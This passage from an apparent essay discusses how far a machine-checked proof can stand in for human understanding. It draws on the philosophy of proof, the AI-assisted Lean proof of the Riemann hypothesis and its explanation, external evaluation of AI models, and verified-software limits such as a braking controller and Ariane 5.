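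Redactions made for commercial reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic mentions information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and competitors would want it. But NDTV, drawing on Reuters, reports that such information can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that disputes over it have been a major obstacle between companies and evaluators. An outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact, which is a good reason to let somebody other than the company decide what to redact.

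Evaluators also keep some test questions secret, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, as those of SWE-bench Verified did. This makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat, but it helps prevent models from being trained on the questions or selected for their scores on them.

A few people can repeat a check without everything being exposed to everyone. Evaluators can work in the company's offices on its computers, and the company can divide sensitive material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Evaluators can also tighten their own security. For example, METR restricts most of its services to approved devices and shows its researchers only the transcripts they are authorised to see (METR, 2026).

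The most promising method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test questions, and only the agreed results come out, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

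## Whether a passed check replaces understanding

Before calculators, bookkeepers often checked additions by casting out nines. To check that 46 + 38 = 84, a bookkeeper adds up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. This turns 46 into 1, 38 into 2 and 84 into 3, and since 1 + 2 = 3, the sum passes. Lean could easily confirm the theorem behind this method, which is that every correct sum passes. A bookkeeper who relies on the theorem might still want to understand it, for any of four reasons:

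- To be sure that it is true. Lean's acceptance serves this purpose at least as well as reading a proof.
- To notice that it is the wrong theorem. Bookkeepers need wrong sums to fail, which the theorem doesn't promise. If somebody writes 48 instead of 84, the digits still reduce to 3 and the mistake passes.
- To repair or extend the method. It works because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a digit counts the same wherever it stands. Someone who knows this can see why swapped digits pass, and can look for a cure. With 11 in place of 9, 10 counts as −1, so the bookkeeper adds and subtracts digits in turn, and swapping two different neighbours always changes the result.
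- To answer for a decision. If money goes missing, somebody will ask the bookkeeper why a passed check seemed good enough.

Sufficiency, the premise that the check certified everything the decision needs, is most plausible when people only need to be sure of a claim. But by 1979, computer scientists and philosophers disputed it even in that case.

### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a written proof does not make a theorem trustworthy by itself. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other, restating it more simply and using it in other work, and this tends to expose errors. The proof that a program is correct gets none of this attention. In the paper's example, a programmer gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours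 later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read that proof or describe it to a colleague, so De Millo and his co-authors saw little reason to believe the message.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Later events in mathematics provide a better reply. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a theorem that Noel Baker published in 1970 about repeatedly applying a function of complex numbers. Mathematicians cited it, built on it and adapted its method for about fifty years. Then one of them noticed a flaw, and two others showed that a key step is false even for a function as simple as e^z + z. Baker's theorem and some of the results that depended on it became open questions again. The theorem had been through the whole social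 process, which had spread the error to other papers.

Readers can also tire before they finish checking a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. The Indian Express reports that the referees gave up on certifying the whole proof after years of work. Hales and others then spent about 20 work-years on a formal version that a computer could check.

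In November 2026, on the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months and, according to *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, found it credible and without major gaps. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find. Masullo had said the draft was not ready to circulate, so this is hardly a fair test of human proofs. But if the reported problems are real, the case shows how much an expert can miss in 940 pages.

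For long proofs, a checker is now better than readers at establishing that a theorem is true. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident in Alpöge's proof before anyone had explained the argument. But De Millo and his co-authors were right that use exposes errors, and this still matters for what the kernel doesn't test, such as the definitions in a new AI-written library. Nobody has used most of those definitions outside the proof that came with them.

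### Tymoczko's Martian

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 1,500 cases and having a computer check them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, or read it through from beginning to end. Nobody could survey this one, so Tymoczko thought that anyone who accepted it was relying on the result of a computer experiment.

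Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the normal way and then begins to announce results whose proofs, he says, are too long for anyone else to follow. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form. We may have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have about Simon, but it comes from experience, like the evidence for a law of physics.

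Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, but doesn't determine whether it is one. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers on paper also depends on his memory and his pen, but nobody calls the result an experiment. Teller seems right about the concept of proof. Tymoczko could accept this and still insist, correctly, that our confidence in a computer proof rests on experience, as does our confidence in a referee.

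The comparison with Simon is also weaker for a Lean proof than it was in 1976. Simon offers only his word, but a doubter can rerun the check on Alpöge's certificate or pick a line and follow it by hand.

### Relying on reasons that other people have

Most people who believe a theorem have never read its proof, whether or not a computer was involved. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing something requires having the evidence oneself, perhaps nobody knew the result. Hardwig preferred to say that people can know something by having good reason to believe that others have the evidence. Otherwise, he thought, only the group as a whole can be said to know it. Kevin Buzzard takes a similar view of mathematics in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Some papers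 have 20 authors who each understand their own part and nobody who understands the whole, and he thinks that is fine.

In both examples, somebody understands each part. This may not be true of Alpöge's 17 million lines, where the chain of reliance can end with a program that ran without reporting an error. Hardwig also emphasised that relying on experts means relying on their honesty. A kernel has no motives, so here we rely on the honesty of the people who report what it did, and they can publish the files.

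Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that people are entitled to accept what they are told if they understand it, unless they have a reason not to. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he extended this to computers. He argued that intelligibility is normally a sign that a message came from something that can reason, or from an instrument that such a being made, so a person may rely on a computer's result without first collecting evidence about the computer.

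Critics such as Elizabeth Fricker reply that this kind of view licenses gullibility, and that a listener needs some positive reason to trust a particular speaker. AI has strengthened their case. Terence Tao points out in Live Science that a bad mathematician used to be a bad writer too, so poor writing warned readers of poor reasoning. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and Tao says that AI "has broken that signal". This is a good reason not to extend Burge's default trust to an AI system's proof in English.

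Trust in a proof checker doesn't have to depend on that default, because public tests, a record of past bugs, and agreement among several programs by different people provide plenty of positive evidence. That trust can greatly change which papers mathematicians build on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, because nobody can check everything. If a paper comes with a formal proof, they can build on it wherever it appeared, which helps unknown authors with correct proofs the most.

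### Noticing that somebody proved the wrong thing

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove that a running program will work. A proof can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and what it does depends on facts about the machine that people can learn only by observation. A proof can therefore show what the program will do if the machine behaves as assumed, but no proof can show that the machine will behave that way.

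Ten well-known computer scientists wrote a furious letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's paper. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treating the problem as one shared by all applied mathematics. An engineer's equations also describe a model of a bridge rather than the steel itself, yet nobody thinks engineers should stop using them.

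Both were right, and the lists of assumptions that seL4's developers publish are close to what each of them wanted. Fetzer's argument still explains why this use of understanding is so hard to delegate. Comparator can establish that two formal statements are the same, but it can't detect that both describe a machine nobody owns. An AI reviewer may well notice, but its opinion is evidence like any other expert's, with nothing like the guarantee that a kernel gives, and the reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote the statement.

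A person can notice such a problem without following the proof. The bookkeeper could discover the problem with casting out nines by carefully reading the theorem's one-sentence statement and comparing it with the mistakes that clerks make.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the dispute over the four-colour theorem came from a desire to understand why the theorem holds, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. He argued that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of that.

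Thurston supported this with a story from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other and their students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. His papers were hard to learn from, and they gave people answers when many had wanted to understand the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and explanations, and that field grew.

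This account is one man's memory of two fields that also differed in other ways. But it is a close precedent for 2026, because Thurston's theorems were correct and the damage happened anyway.

On 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Tao made a similar argument in a lecture at Caltech called *Math 2.0*. The Indian Express reports that he said solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that continuing to pursue solutions alone is "actively harmful" to mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final solution, so an AI system that reaches the solution quickly may keep people from developing ideas they would have found along the way.

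This is Goodhart's law applied to mathematics. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that someone had found a new idea. Understanding AI reports that Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old kinds. A machine that optimises for solved problems may weaken that link. The machine may also produce new ideas but leave them where nobody can easily find them, which seems closer to what happened in November.

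Efim Zelmanov, one of Bayer's co-authors, goes further than Tao. If a computer verified a proof but he could see no big ideas in it, he would probably keep working on the problem as before. That is sensible for a mathematician who wants ideas, but not for one who only needs to cite the theorem.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the work, and that Claude then took parts of the argument further than he could fully follow. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as writing that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later apologised and said the figure was a joke.

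Other people quickly worked out the proof's overall structure. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into fourteen components and three stages.

The first stage sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime numbers. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, and that a central idea is a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In a simple version with whole numbers, a non-zero number divisible by 2³ and by 5² must be at least 200. So if somebody constructs a non-zero number and shows by other means that it is smaller than B, the primes that divide it can't be too many or too large. The sum of their logarithms, with each prime counted as often as it divides the number, is at most the logarithm of B.

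In the second stage, the proof uses this limit to rule out zeros on one side of the critical line. A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to the sum over primes up to x, and the wave's height grows like x^β. Because a wave has peaks as well as troughs, one with β above 1/2 would eventually exceed an upper limit that grows only slightly faster than x^(1/2). The proof establishes the limit only on certain stretches of x, each running from some number Y to Y^1.5, but these stretches occur arbitrarily far out. Further analysis rules out the possibility that such a wave stays within the limit because other waves cancel it or because it peaks only between the stretches.

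The last stage uses the fact that nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the critical line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Number theorists have long used arguments like the last two stages. Naskręcki places the real difficulty in the first stage, and nobody has yet explained it fully. On 22 November, two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working draft, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. In it he derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit and two further estimates. He reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. He also works through the simplest case in full.

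*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it has a gap in the same region because it states the arithmetic bound it needs without deriving it. Two longer texts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages according to Root.cz, do follow the formal proof step by step. AI systems did much of the writing, and no person had independently reviewed either text in full by the start of December.

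People therefore understand fairly well why the limit on primes implies the hypothesis, but much less well why the limit holds. That is fast progress for two weeks. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

### Certainty first, explanation later

There is a case for checking a proof before trying to understand it. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a serious error that took him another year to repair. People who studied the first version before then were learning a proof that didn't work. Anyone who spends 2027 studying Alpöge's proof knows that there is a valid argument to find. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form that people can follow.

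A checker also makes it safe to simplify a proof. Every shortcut in an ordinary proof may introduce an error, but with a formal proof, somebody can replace a thousand files, run the checker on the same five statements, and know within hours whether the new version still proves them.

The 76,000-line rewrite by Sernau and colleagues is the best example. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers had first tried to shrink the original by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. They found only 6.6% of the code belonged to the final argument, and the rest built the tools for it. Most of those tools were necessary, so deletion could remove only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

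Sernau and Claude replaced defined terms with their definitions, turning the proof into one long, flat text. They looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, then packed the result into new definitions. In some places they needed different mathematics. The time to build the proof fell from 21 hours on a powerful machine to an hour or two on an ordinary one.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand, though. The edition that Sernau's team produced for readers has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both. When they came out, no mathematician had read either from start to finish.

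The proof was also extended before anyone had fully explained it. Nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math (2026) adapted the method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. A simple example of a totally real field is the set of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. The extension moves the central comparison to different geometric objects, so it isn't a mechanical copy of the original. If the three axioms it adds are right, this is strong evidence that a result can be extended without any person understanding the whole of it.

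Extending a result requires more than the checker's verdict. Axiom Math extended the certificate itself. It could not have done so from a zero-knowledge proof, which would have shown that a valid certificate existed without revealing it.

The four-colour theorem shows that an explanation may take a very long time to find. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the nearly 1,500 cases to 633, and Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof in 2005. The proof became simpler and people became more certain of it, but almost thirty years after the original proof, it still needed a computer to go through the cases. Better AI systems may find explanations faster. But somebody has to want the explanation enough to work on it, and fewer people will in a field that people have left, as they left foliations.

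### Answering for a result

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he didn't fully understand. This would be a serious charge if readers had needed to trust Alpöge's judgement, but he said openly what he hadn't mastered and published everything they needed to check the result without him.

The complaint is stronger if it is about who does the remaining work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that nobody should flood mathematicians with unverified proofs and expect them to check them unpaid. Alpöge's proof came in a form that machines could check, which answers much of her objection, but dozens of people have since spent their time working out its argument.

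STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

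A video is weak evidence of understanding, since an author can rehearse a script that an AI model wrote. Answers to unexpected questions would be harder to fake, but a recording can't include them. The rule may mainly ensure that someone stands behind each paper in public and will be embarrassed if it turns out to be wrong or empty. A checker can't fill that role, because a kernel faces no consequences if it accepts a false proof and can't explain why the theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that journals have to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness. It will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 + 18 = 35.

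The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules also leave the final decision to people. Business Standard lists the conditions as publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, which roughly make the social process described in 1979 a formal requirement. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, and the institute has not yet decided what to do about Alpöge.

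### A braking controller in the rain

A theorem in pure mathematics stays true whatever the weather. Suppose a company runs driverless delivery vehicles at up to 20 metres per second. A proof assistant has accepted this theorem about the program that controls the brakes:

If the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 metres per second every second, and the program starts braking 45 metres before a stationary obstacle, the vehicle stops in time.

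At speed v and deceleration a, a vehicle needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres, so the vehicle stops 5 metres short of an obstacle 45 metres away. If rain reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second, or 23 kilometres an hour. The theorem is still true and the checker made no mistake, because the theorem assumed a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

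Somebody had to notice that the rain mattered. A sensor could have done so, because the required deceleration appears in the theorem and a computer can compare it with what the brakes achieve. The assumption that obstacles are stationary is more dangerous if the formal model treats every obstacle as a fixed point. The theorem then doesn't list it as a separate assumption, and only a person or an AI system that has considered that a van might reverse will notice it.

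The repair is easy by comparison. With a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle can stop within 45 metres from any speed up to √360, or nearly 19, metres per second, so a limit of 18 metres per second would work. An AI system could write the new proof and the checker could accept it without anyone at the company following the argument. But the deceleration figure has to come from measurements on wet roads, and a sheet of ice would make it wrong again.

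After the crash, the manager who sent the vehicles out can't defend the decision by saying that the software was verified, because the theorem applied only under stated conditions. A manager who knew those conditions, had a way to detect when they failed and kept the vehicles in when it rained could defend the decision without having read the proof. The manager needs to understand the guarantee, which is usually much shorter than the proof and sometimes harder to get right.

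The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, relied on an analysis that didn't hold for the new rocket. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but left this one unprotected because they had concluded from their analysis that the number would stay well within the limit. It did on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

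The official inquiry found that the source code didn't explain why that conversion had no protection, and that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance system's requirements. A formal proof would have helped with the missing explanation, because the theorem would have stated the limit on horizontal speed as a condition. A checker could then have compared that limit with the new flight path and rejected the software, if anyone had thought to supply the path.
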